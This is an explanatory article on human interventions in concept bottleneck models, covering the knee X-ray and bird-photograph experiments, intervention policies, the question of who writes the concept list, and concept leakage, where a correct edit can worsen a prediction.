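# Human editing of an AI system's intermediate summary before it predicts

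## What it means to edit a model's summary before it decides

Most machine-learning systems that grade images or classify text go straight from input to answer. A neural network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, for example, computes thousands of numbers along the way, but the radiologist who must decide whether to trust the grade can't interpret them. Some systems instead describe the case in terms a person can read, then compute the answer from that description. The description may be a list of named properties with a value for each (such as "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint space") or a few sentences of prose. A person who knows the subject can compare it with the case and correct it before the system computes its answer.

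A property on such a list is called a concept, and a model that computes its prediction from concept values is a concept bottleneck model. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into one by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match human labels for that concept. Systems from 2009 had already recognised faces and animals using named attributes, but networks trained to go straight from input to answer later became more accurate. Koh and colleagues focused on having a person correct the concept values, and tested such corrections on knee X-rays and bird photographs.

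### Encoder, predictor, edit

An encoder g turns the input x, such as the pixels of an X-ray, into the summary c = g(x). A predictor f then turns the summary into the prediction y = f(c). Since y = f(g(x)), the X-ray influences the prediction only through c, the bottleneck.

An edit, which research papers usually call an intervention, is a change that a person makes to c before f computes the prediction. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) uses c̃ for the corrected version of c and ỹ = f(c̃) for the resulting prediction. In the paper's example, the encoder misses the striped chest of a bird in a photograph, and the predictor predicts the wrong species. The user switches "striped chest" on, and the same predictor then predicts the right one. As in this example, a system may show a first prediction and recompute it after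 the edit. The edit changes neither g nor f, so it corrects only that case, and the encoder may well miss a similar striped chest in the next photograph.

A small knee model with invented figures shows the arithmetic. It has two concepts, spurs and narrowing, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and its predictor combines them like this:

score = −2 + 3 × spurs + 2 × narrowing

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a probability of severe arthritis. A score of 0 gives 50%, large positive scores give values near 100%, and large negative scores give values near 0%. For one patient, the encoder puts spurs at 0.1 and narrowing at 0.9. The score is −2 + 0.3 + 1.8 = 0.1, so the probability is about 52%. A radiologist looks at the same X-ray, sees spurs, and sets that entry to 1. The score becomes −2 + 3 + 1.8 = 2.8, and the probability rises to about 94%.

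The radiologist didn't need an opinion on the overall grade to do this. Koh and colleagues think edits are particularly useful when people can judge the concepts more easily than the answer. For example, far more people can identify the colour of a bird's wing than its exact species.

Altering the model's input resembles editing its summary. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for concept bottleneck models, gives both options for a detector of dots on skin: the user can set a false "dots" value to 0, or digitally enhance missed dots in the photograph until the detector picks them up. The encoder still produces the summary of an enhanced photograph, whereas a corrected value comes from the user.

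A what-if question works the same way as an edit but has a different purpose. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ground-truth interventions, which replace the encoder's value with the true one, from do-interventions, which set a fixed value and can measure how far the concept moves the prediction. In the invented model, if the radiologist sets narrowing to 0 for a patient whose joint really is narrow, the probability drops from 52% to about 15%. The radiologist learns how strongly the prediction depends on narrowing without correcting the summary.

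An edit also does not change the knee itself. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which they suppose is a sign of arthritis but not a cause. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade, because the predictor uses the correlation between swelling and arthritis, even though inducing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis.

There are still few user studies of these models, as Bogani and colleagues note, and researchers commonly simulate the editor. In an oracle edit, the experimenter replaces the encoder's value with the true value recorded in the dataset. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define this edit for any set S of concepts. Entry i takes its true value c_i if i belongs to S, and otherwise keeps the encoder's value ĉ_i. The edit is complete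 if S contains every concept. They expect real edits to be partial, since a model may have hundreds of concepts, too many to expect anyone to check.

### Four faults, one of them easy to edit

A wrong prediction from the knee model can have four different causes, and only one of them is plainly within an editor's reach.

The error in this example is a mischaracterisation, meaning an entry in the summary that is false of the case. The X-ray showed spurs, but the entry for spurs was 0.1. Overwriting the entry corrected the prediction because every later step worked correctly.

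An omission is harder to deal with. If the patient also has a fracture and the model has no entry for fractures, the radiologist has nowhere to record it and the predictor has no weight to apply to it. The answer can then be wrong even if both existing entries are accurate. Researchers call such a set of concepts incomplete, but they define the term in slightly different ways. Verghese and colleagues define it as H(Y | C) > 0, meaning that some uncertainty (entropy, written H) about the outcome Y remains when the values of all the concepts C are known. Barbiero and colleagues define it as I(Y; C) < I(Y; X), meaning that the concepts carry less information about the outcome than the input X does. Here I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their definition fits the fracture better because it identifies information that was in the X-ray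 but is missing from the summary, whereas H(Y | C) can exceed zero simply because the outcome is hard to determine from any X-ray.

A prose summary loosens the restriction somewhat. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) presents systems in which one language model summarises what a student knows and a second makes predictions from that summary. A teacher can add a fact that was missing from the data, but the second model may not give it the proper weight.

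Suppose the predictor has learned a wrong rule, giving spurs a weight of 0.3 instead of 3. The radiologist sets spurs to 1 and leaves narrowing at 0.9, so both entries are accurate. The score is then −2 + 0.3 + 1.8 = 0.1, which gives 52%, whereas the correct rule would give 94%. Even falsifying the summary by setting both entries to their maximum would raise the figure only to 57%, so no edit by the radiologist could produce the right answer.

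Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, treat bad concepts and bad weights as separate bugs. They propose first checking whether the available concepts suffice for the right answer in the case at hand, then correcting the weights if they do and the concepts if they do not. A human expert makes either repair by giving the model corrective feedback to train on, which changes the model itself, unlike overwriting one patient's values. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction for a model built from readable logical rules, in which users replace concept values at test time and experts add or rewrite rules during training.

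Finally, the predictor may use something other than what an entry's name means. Suppose the developers, worried about omissions, give the predictor an extra input r that comes straight from the pixels and has no name:

score = −2 + 3 × spurs + 2 × narrowing + r

For this patient r is 2.7, because the direct path has already picked up the spurs that the encoder missed. The unedited score is 2.8, which gives the right probability, 94%. The radiologist sees the value 0.1 for spurs and correctly changes it to 1. Because r doesn't change, the spurs are now counted twice, and the score rises to 5.5 and the probability to 99.6%. Koh and colleagues gave this as the drawback of any such side channel, because nobody can cleanly change a single concept while another path may carry the same information.

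A mismatch can also arise without a visible side channel. The concept values may carry information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call leakage, or a concept's meaning may have drifted in training, so that "spurs" tracks some other feature of the image. Correcting the value for one patient would leave that drift in place. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) proposes a model with stored prototypes whose concept labels a person can inspect and change, and classifies such changes as model editing.

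### What has to be true for an edit to help

For an edit to work as intended, the person must notice that an entry in the summary is wrong and know the right value. The prediction must also depend on that entry in the way the entry's name suggests.

To notice an error, a reader has to compare the summary with the X-ray, because a value of 0.1 for spurs looks ordinary on its own. A reader who trusts the machine may not check. The reader also has to know the right value. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who realises that an apparent bone spur is an artefact of the image, but a less certain colleague might suspect the same entry without having a better number to offer. In the invented model, entering 0.5 as a compromise gives a probability of about 79%, which reflects the radiologist's doubt more than the condition of the patient's knee. If the radiologist is mistaken and there are no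 spurs, changing the entry to 1 makes a fair summary less accurate, and the probability still rises from 52% to 94%.

An editor cannot check the model's dependence on the entry by looking at the case, because that dependence is a property of the model. Koh and colleagues say that edits are valid only to the extent that the model's concepts align with the true ones. They estimate this alignment by concept accuracy, which is how often the encoder's values match human labels on cases held back from training. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, consider that measure insufficient, because a concept can match its labels well and still carry information about something else. They also require that concepts with the same name have the same meaning for the person and the machine. The labels themselves can cause a mismatch in meaning, because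 they often come from existing datasets whose annotators may have used a word differently from the expert reading the summary.

Similar requirements appear in legal and philosophical work on human oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Noticing an error in the summary and knowing the right value are part of the knowledge requirement, and the prediction's dependence on the edited entry is part of causal power. They warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. An editable entry with a weight near zero would be one. The conditions for a useful edit take the other two requirements, self-control and fitting intentions, for granted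 by assuming an attentive and well-meaning editor.

In an oracle edit, the experimenter supplies the right value for each selected concept. The experiment therefore tests only whether the prediction responds properly, not whether a person would notice the error or know the right value. A good result is weak evidence of how well a tired radiologist would do. Meeting all three conditions also doesn't guarantee a better answer. If two wrong entries cancel each other out, correcting only one can move the prediction further from the truth.

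### Explanations that come after the decision

Most AI explanations people know are post hoc, meaning that they are produced after a decision and play no part in computing it. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) include among these methods SHAP and LIME, which score each input feature's contribution, and saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an image. They call the resulting explanation a model of the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of how such an explanation can mislead. A model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so a second model that explains the first by race could reproduce its predictions fairly accurately and still misdescribe how it reached them. Removing race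 from that explanation would not change the prediction. Editing concept values can also have no effect on the answer, as in the networks Koh and colleagues point to, which predict the concepts and the answer side by side from the same input.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually determined the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since nearly every method fails in some cases. Faithfulness is hard to measure because established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One test keeps only the words that an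 explanation marks as important and checks that the prediction stays the same. Another deletes those words and checks that the model no longer makes that prediction. If a text contains two equally good clues and the explanation marks only one, the explanation can pass the first test and fail the second.

A summary that feeds the predictor has an advantage as an explanation, because the prediction really does come from it. But Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" as unproven until someone has tested it. In the knee model, for example, the formula shows that the spurs entry has a weight of 3 in the score, but not that the number in that entry measures spurs.

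## Knee X-rays and bird photographs: the first tests of correcting a model's concepts

Koh and colleagues tested edits on knee X-rays and bird photographs, and later research has relied far more on the bird photographs. *Measuring What Matters* surveys 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020, of which 72 use the bird photographs and 6 use the knee X-rays.

### The two datasets

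The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of developing it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where an observation is one knee at one visit. The model had to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity that they simplified to four levels, 0 to 3. They dropped any concept that was absent from at least 95% of the training data, which left ten, each with a graded value: bone spurs at four places in the joint, hardened bone at the same four places, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. Radiologists use these features to assign the grade, so the concepts nearly define it.

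The bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one non-expert crowdworker had marked 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The marks were noisy, since one worker might call a belly red and another reddish-brown, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were marked as having black wings, they gave all of them that mark. They kept the 112 yes-or-no concepts that at least ten species had after the vote. All photographs of a species therefore share the same "true" values, whatever each photograph shows.

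### Three ways to train the encoder and the predictor

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that grows as predictions move away from the recorded values. Let L_C be the loss on the concepts, added up over all of them, and L_Y the loss on the final answer. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- Independent: the encoder g minimises L_C(g(x), c) and the predictor f minimises L_Y(f(c), y). The predictor learns from the true concept values.
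- Sequential: the encoder learns first, in the same way. The predictor then minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so it learns from the encoder's values, mistakes included.
- Joint: both parts learn together by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c).

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts correctly, relative to predicting the answer correctly. As λ approaches 0, the joint model becomes an ordinary network trained without the concept labels. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the knee X-rays and 0.01 for the bird photographs.

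The scheme affects what happens when someone edits a value. Suppose the encoder rarely outputs more than 0.7 for spurs, even when they are obvious. A sequential predictor learns to treat 0.7 as a clear case and sees almost no training examples with a value of 1, which is what an editor would enter. An independent predictor was trained on such values, but without edits it has to predict from the encoder's less certain ones.

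Before any edits, the models made these errors on test data:

| Model | Knee grade (root-mean-square error, in grades) | Bird species (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays, where the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On bird photographs, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. The encoders were accurate when judged by the dataset's labels, getting about 3% of bird concepts wrong. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the same concepts from the internal activations of an ordinary bird network, about 9% were wrong.

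The researchers also built a harder bird test by pasting each bird onto a new background. In training, each species always appeared against one kind of background, and for the test they changed which background went with each species. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Because each concept occurs in many species, it appears against many backgrounds, so the background is a less useful clue for the encoder.

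### Entering the corrected value

Knee concepts are graded numbers, so an editor can enter the true value directly. Bird concepts are yes-or-no. For each one, the encoder produces a raw score, or logit, which the logistic function turns into a probability. If the predictor takes probabilities, the editor can enter 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent".

The sequential and joint bird models took the raw scores instead. Entering a raw score of 1 would mean a probability of only 73%, and complete certainty would need an infinite score. Koh and colleagues entered the 95th percentile of each concept's raw scores across the training photographs for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". They call this ad hoc. It looks weakest for rare concepts. If only 5% of birds have a feature, the 95th percentile falls roughly where the scores for birds with that feature begin, so the edit may enter a score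 that only weakly indicates "present".

To find out whether this mattered, they trained another joint model whose predictor took probabilities. Its error before edits was higher, 22.4% against 19.9%, but it responded better to edits.

### What the corrections achieved

All the edits were oracle edits. For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues used held-back validation patients to measure how much correcting each concept alone improved the predicted grade. They then corrected the concepts from most to least helpful, using the same order for every test patient. Two corrections reduced the error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, although it had been slightly worse than the other two before editing.

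For the bird photographs, they corrected related concepts together, assuming that a person asked about wing colour would name the colour rather than answer a yes-or-no question for each possible colour. They chose the groups at random and had to correct several to produce a large gain. The independent model again benefited most. The joint model that took raw scores, which was the most accurate of the three before editing, was the only one that edits did not improve.

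Two further knee experiments showed that accuracy before editing is a poor guide to the gain from editing. In the first, Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with λ at 0.01, so that the grade counted far more than the concepts. Replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error, presumably because the values no longer represented the concepts they were named after. In the second, they swapped the three-layer predictor for a single linear layer, which adds up weighted concept values like the invented knee model. The two versions were about equally accurate before edits, but edits improved the linear one less. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference, which appeared even with independent training, where both predictors had learned from true values.

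They took the knee results as a hint that a radiologist working with such a model might outperform either one alone, but they thought it would take careful studies with people to show this.

### What the oracle knew

*Measuring What Matters* also simulates an editor who, unlike an oracle, makes mistakes. The test uses pictures of invented robots that a model sorts into two types by their body parts. A standard concept bottleneck model classified 84.5% of the robots correctly without edits. With a perfect editor who corrected at most one uncertain concept per robot, accuracy rose to 91.8%. With a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, it rose to 88.6%, then fell to 86.0% when the expert went through all the uncertain concepts. Such an expert helps only on concepts where the encoder is less than 80% accurate, so checking more concepts can undo part of the gain.

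The gain from editing also depends on which entries the editor gets wrong. A language model that answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly achieved only 11% of the gain from perfect edits, while the simulated expert achieved 42%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the entry that most often needed correcting.

The knee labels are fairly close to what a real editor could supply, since most of the concept values come from a single radiologist's reading. But the study's radiologists assessed spurs and hardened bone only in participants who had reached grade 2 on the original scale in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, the dataset's processing set these concepts to zero. A "true" zero can therefore come from a low grade rather than a radiologist's reading. Assuming zero in these cases is medically reasonable, but it gives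 the oracle some information about the answer.

The problem is much larger for the birds. All photographs of a species have the same concept list, and each species has a different list, so the complete list identifies the species. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, corrected every concept and got an error of 0%. On a set of skin photographs that doctors had labelled one by one, the error was still about 29% with every concept corrected.

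Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species labels with the crowdworkers' original marks for each photograph and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. An encoder that reproduced those marks exactly would therefore score about 82% against the species labels. Koh and colleagues' encoders scored about 97%, which is possible only if they partly recognise the species and fill in its usual features. Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the crowdworkers' marks, and the best one identified 37.5% of the birds. That isn't a strict ceiling, since the marks contain errors and a photograph can show finer detail than a yes or no, but it is far below the 70% or more that concept bottleneck models usually reach on this dataset.

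Saralajew and colleagues then examined which part of the picture each concept value came from, using a model that bases each value on one small patch. When they trained it on species labels, it usually based its values for body, wing and tail concepts on the bird's head, which is the best clue to the species. Training on labels for each photograph made this less common but did not eliminate it. If the model's value for "black wing" depends on the head, a person who corrects it by looking at the wing is not correcting what the model used. The researchers did not test edits, so how much this harms editing is an inference.

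Shin and colleagues also tested edits without the majority vote. Correcting concepts at random, or starting with the most uncertain, no longer reduced the error. Even when they always corrected the entry furthest from its label, the error began to rise after about ten corrections. Some of this may be due to the crowdworkers' mistakes, which the vote had smoothed out. Even so, the encouraging bird results depend heavily on majority-vote labels, which no editor could determine from a photograph.

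Because of the vote, a correct edit can also make the prediction worse. Most of the black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that for those with white underparts, the model tends to predict the right species when the entry is wrongly set to black. An editor who looks at the picture and enters white may push the prediction towards another species.

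Hidden features cause a separate problem. Koh and colleagues wanted to avoid correcting the entry for a wing that the photograph doesn't show. They say in their main text that they left such entries alone, but in their appendix that they set them to 0. Shin and colleagues call the second practice common and tested it on photographs for which the encoder already had every concept right, so the edits should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its original level. A 0 for "black wings" means that the bird lacks them, even if its wings are just out of sight, because these models have no value for "can't tell".

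### Which entry to check first

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the word "policy" for the rule that selects a concept to edit, and "strategy" for the way of setting its new value. A policy matters because checking takes time. Shin and colleagues estimate from timings recorded in the bird dataset that checking takes about 0.7 seconds per concept, or more than a minute for all 112. Running the encoder took about 0.02 seconds, so some extra computation is worthwhile if it saves the editor a few checks.

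They compared six policies. One picks concepts at random, and the others rank them by a score. The invented knee model from earlier, whose own score is −2 + 3 × spurs + 2 × narrowing, can illustrate these rankings. For a new patient, the encoder puts spurs at 0.3 and narrowing at 0.6, which gives a model score of 0.1 and a 52% probability of severe arthritis. Suppose the X-ray clearly shows both features, so that a fully corrected summary would give 95%.

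| Policy | Spurs | Narrowing | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain entry: 1 divided by the distance from 0.5 | 5 | 10 | Narrowing |
| Largest contribution: value times weight | 0.9 | 1.2 | Narrowing |
| Largest expected change in the prediction | 0.165 | 0.106 | Spurs |
| Largest expected fall in the prediction's uncertainty | 0.161 | 0.106 | Spurs |
| Largest actual error: distance from the true value | 0.7 | 0.4 | Spurs |

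If the radiologist finds no spurs, the probability falls from 52% to 31%, and if she finds spurs, it rises to 90%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, is 0.094 for the first change and 0.330 for the second. The encoder's value implies a 30% chance of spurs, so the expected change is 0.7 × 0.094 + 0.3 × 0.330 = 0.165. For narrowing, the probability would become 25% or 71%, and the same calculation gives an expected change of 0.106.

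A radiologist with time for one check would bring the probability to 90% by checking spurs, but only to 71% by checking narrowing. The spurs entry has more weight, although the narrowing entry is less certain. Ranking by actual error also puts spurs first. That policy requires the true values, so nobody can use it in practice, but Shin and colleagues included it as a benchmark.

On the bird photographs, with species labels, correcting the most uncertain concepts first halved the error after 12 corrections, compared with 43 when concepts were chosen at random. At 0.7 seconds per correction, that is about 8 seconds of work instead of 30. The advantage was smaller when concepts were corrected in groups, with 7 of the 28 groups needed instead of 11. Dividing a fixed total number of corrections across many photographs, so that difficult ones got more, worked better than giving each photograph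 the same number.

No policy was best in every test. On the skin photographs, where the task was to separate benign from malignant conditions, the expected change in the prediction worked best, though its lead over random selection was smaller. With sequential or joint training, edits to the skin model increased the error under every policy. All the usable policies also tend to miss errors that the encoder makes with confidence. If the encoder gives spurs a probability of 0.02 when they are plainly there, the entry looks certain, and the expected-change calculation gives almost no weight to the possibility of finding spurs. Shin and colleagues found that uncertainty became a poorer guide in simulations with very noisy inputs, probably because it no longer tracked the encoder's mistakes.

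*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory of the model's past mistakes, which could help with confident errors. When a new case resembles one the model got wrong, the system can flag it for a person or reuse the earlier correction automatically. One person's edit can then help with later cases, but a mistaken edit could spread the same way.

In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Shen, Hsu and colleagues instead train small decision trees to imitate the predictor, using concepts that are either on or off. Each path through a tree involves at most three concepts, such as "long legs and no webbed feet". For a given case, the method finds the paths that apply and ranks them by how unevenly they affect the possible answers. A path that strongly favours one species over others comes first, and the editor checks the concepts on it.

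The trees classified 75.9% of birds correctly, compared with 79.8% for the original predictor. But they selected more useful checks than random selection or a ranking based on the weights of a linear predictor. On the birds with shuffled backgrounds, the tree model reached the same accuracy after 7 rounds of edits as the linear model did after 30. Each round can cover up to three concepts, so the number of entries checked is larger than the number of rounds.

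Shen and colleagues also tested the methods on news articles and restaurant reviews. These had no human concept labels, so three doctoral students labelled a small set of cases the model had got wrong. Ranking by linear weights did worse than random selection, while the tree method corrected more predictions and needed fewer rounds. In one review, a customer praised the food and service but wanted the music turned down. The model predicted five stars instead of four because it gave too much weight to "customer expectations", which the review did not mention. The tree method put that concept among the first three to check, and one edit corrected the rating. No other method in the comparison corrected it.

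### Who writes the list of concepts

An editor can check only the concepts on the list, so it matters who chose them. The knee list came from radiology, where the terms have established meanings and specialists learn to recognise the features. This is the best case for an editor. A short list also helps. When Bogani and colleagues tested editing with real users, they limited their models to six concepts to reduce the mental load.

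People can still leave something out of a list of concepts. One set of robot concepts in *Measuring What Matters* imitates a list written by annotators who have seen only some of the robots. It includes the six foot shapes in their sample, but the test robots have four others. For a robot with one of those four shapes, all six entries are correctly marked "absent", and the list has no entry for whether the foot is pointed or flat. With every concept corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

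Language models can write a list with far less human effort, but some of the entries may be impossible to judge. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), De Santis, Tong and colleagues found "warm to the touch" and "medical report" among the concepts that a language model had proposed for photographs of skin lesions. Someone looking at a photograph cannot check whether a lesion is warm, though a doctor examining the patient could. Good accuracy also does not show that the concept names mean anything. De Santis and colleagues cite earlier work in which lists of random words performed as well as sensible concepts, as long as the list was long enough and the predictor could use all of it.

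Automated lists also did badly in the robot experiments. The researchers tried one list with machine-made labels, one written by a language model and one made of single words ranked by an image-and-text model. Perfect edits reduced the basic model's accuracy by an average of about 15, 8 and 5 percentage points respectively, mainly because of leakage.

De Santis and colleagues instead take the concepts from a network that has already learned the task, as MIT News reported in March 2026 in *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the original network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any image. They then show a language model, GPT-4.1, ten images that strongly activate a feature and ten that do not, and have it suggest a name for the feature. GPT-4.1 also marks whether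 the named concept is present in up to about 1,000 images, for roughly 14 cents per concept. Finally, the researchers train a new concept layer on those marks and a simple linear predictor on top of it.

They also limited how many concepts a prediction could depend on, so that about five concepts, on average, accounted for 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. Under that limit, the model identified 73.7% of the birds, compared with 76.7% for the original network and 58.1% for an earlier method that got its concepts from a language model. On skin lesions it reached 72.8%, compared with 79.4% for the original network. "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours," De Santis told MIT News.

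Five influential entries are quicker for an editor to check than a hundred, but their names are less dependable than a radiologist's terms. De Santis and colleagues call a name "only a hypothesis" about what a feature responds to, so they train a new layer on the marked images instead of using the features directly. GPT-4.1 supplies both the names and the marks, so nobody has independently established the right value for each image. In one skin-lesion case, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Setting that concept to zero changed the prediction to the correct diagnosis. A dermatologist could look for such nests in the image and make the same edit. But the model also linked ordinary moles to several terms about skin tone, and De Santis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 had misread the highlighting they used to show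 it where a feature was active. A dermatologist could judge the patient's skin tone accurately and still not know what changing that entry would correct.

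## When a correct edit makes the prediction worse

An expert can enter the true value of a concept and still make the prediction worse. This happened with the knee model that Koh and colleagues trained with little weight on the concepts, and with some of the skin models that Shin and colleagues tested. The most studied cause is leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes, and a correct edit can erase that information.

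### One number, two messages

In an invented example, a model sorts photographs of birds into species A and species B. Both species have a striped chest, so the concept "striped chest" is true of every photograph and should be useless for telling them apart. But under joint training, the encoder can learn to vary the concept's value with some other difference, such as the shape of the bill, and output 0.95 for species A and 0.70 for species B. The predictor then answers A when the value is above 0.8 and B when it is below. Every prediction is right, and so is every concept value by the usual test, since 0.95 and 0.70 both count as "present".

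An expert now looks at a bird of species B. Its chest is plainly striped, and she reads the value of 0.70 as uncertainty, so she sets the entry to 1. That is above 0.8, so the prediction switches to A. If she confirms the stripes in every photograph, every B is classified as A. With equal numbers of each species, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

The loss used in training favours this outcome. A common loss for yes-or-no concepts is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true value. For a striped bird, that is 0.05 at a value of 0.95 and 0.36 at 0.70, so the lower value adds about 0.31. Telling A from B with certainty instead of guessing reduces the species loss by about 0.69. The leak therefore lowers the total loss even when the concepts and the answer have equal weight. At a concept weight of 0.01, which Koh and colleagues used for their birds, the leak adds only 0.003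 to the concept part of the loss.

The expert has no better number to enter. In this model 0.95 and 0.70 both stand for "present", and she could choose between them only if she already knew the species.

### The first demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) retrained the knee models with a single concept each. A predictor given the concept's true value was off by 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with the same single concept were off by only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten, so the single entry must have carried much more information about the knee than the concept it was named for. Models trained independently or sequentially had errors much closer to those of the predictor given the true value, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training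 might be the only scheme that works as intended.

Sequential training can leak too, even though the encoder learns the concepts before anyone trains it on the task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all the 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digit images and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were both false for every remaining image. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's two values. It was right 69% of the time, although it should have done no better than chance.

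The extra information came from variation among the probabilities that count as "no". The encoder's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, so a digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a different value from one that looks nothing like it. The two values therefore preserve some information about the digit's overall shape, which is a clue to whether it is odd or even.

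Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding an unlabelled entry for whatever the named concepts missed. In their invented task, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true. A jointly trained model with only two of the concepts on its list scored 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, although the true values of those two concepts allow at most 0.875. When an unlabelled third entry was added, it did not reliably represent the missing concept, and the named entries still contained information about each other. Forcing the entries to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated quantities can still share information.

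*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) turned these findings into a general objection. Training rewards an entry for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a single entry could encode the whole image and still satisfy the training objective.

They tested this on images of objects, where the task was to name the shape. The concept list left out the object's position. Models that passed only yes-or-no concept values to the predictor got about 24% right, while an ordinary concept bottleneck model got 99.9%. The ordinary model's concept values removed 28% of the uncertainty about the object's horizontal position, compared with 35% for a network trained without concepts. They also removed 7% of the uncertainty about the vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task.

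### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy doesn't reveal leakage, as the striped birds show. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from real training runs. Two models of simple three-dimensional shapes both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When every concept was replaced with its true value, one model did as well as a predictor trained on true values, while the other fell 67 percentage points short.

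They propose two scores. The concepts-task leakage score asks how much more the encoder's value ĉ reveals about the answer y than the true value c does:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

I is mutual information and H is entropy. In the bird example the two species are equally common, so H(y) is 1 bit. The true value of "striped chest" is always "present", so it carries no information about the species and I(c; y) is 0. The encoder's value is enough to identify the species, so I(ĉ; y) is 1 bit. The score is therefore 1, the maximum. The interconcept leakage score makes the same kind of comparison between two concepts. It is positive if the encoder's values for "striped chest" and "hooked bill" share more information than the true values do.

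Across eight test settings, the first score had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy shortfall after edits. The interconcept score usually had a slightly lower correlation. The correlation for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and the score itself was well above zero even for models designed so that they could not leak.

Edits can be used to detect leakage, but not to rule it out. If accuracy falls when experimenters replace every concept value with the truth, the predictor must have been using something that the true values do not contain. Parisini and colleagues therefore treat poor performance under edits as proof of leakage. This reasoning applies to results over a whole test set. A single bad edit is weaker evidence, since correcting one of two errors that cancel out can also spoil a prediction.

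A model can predict well after an edit and still have a leak. If other entries on the list also separated species A from species B, the predictor could recover the right answer from them after an edit, even though the value for "striped chest" was still leaking. Concept embedding models are a real example. For each concept, they compute two vectors (long lists of numbers) from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the concept's probability. An edit selects one of the two. Both vectors can carry information about the image beyond the concept, yet Parisini and colleagues found that such models can leak more and respond better to edits.

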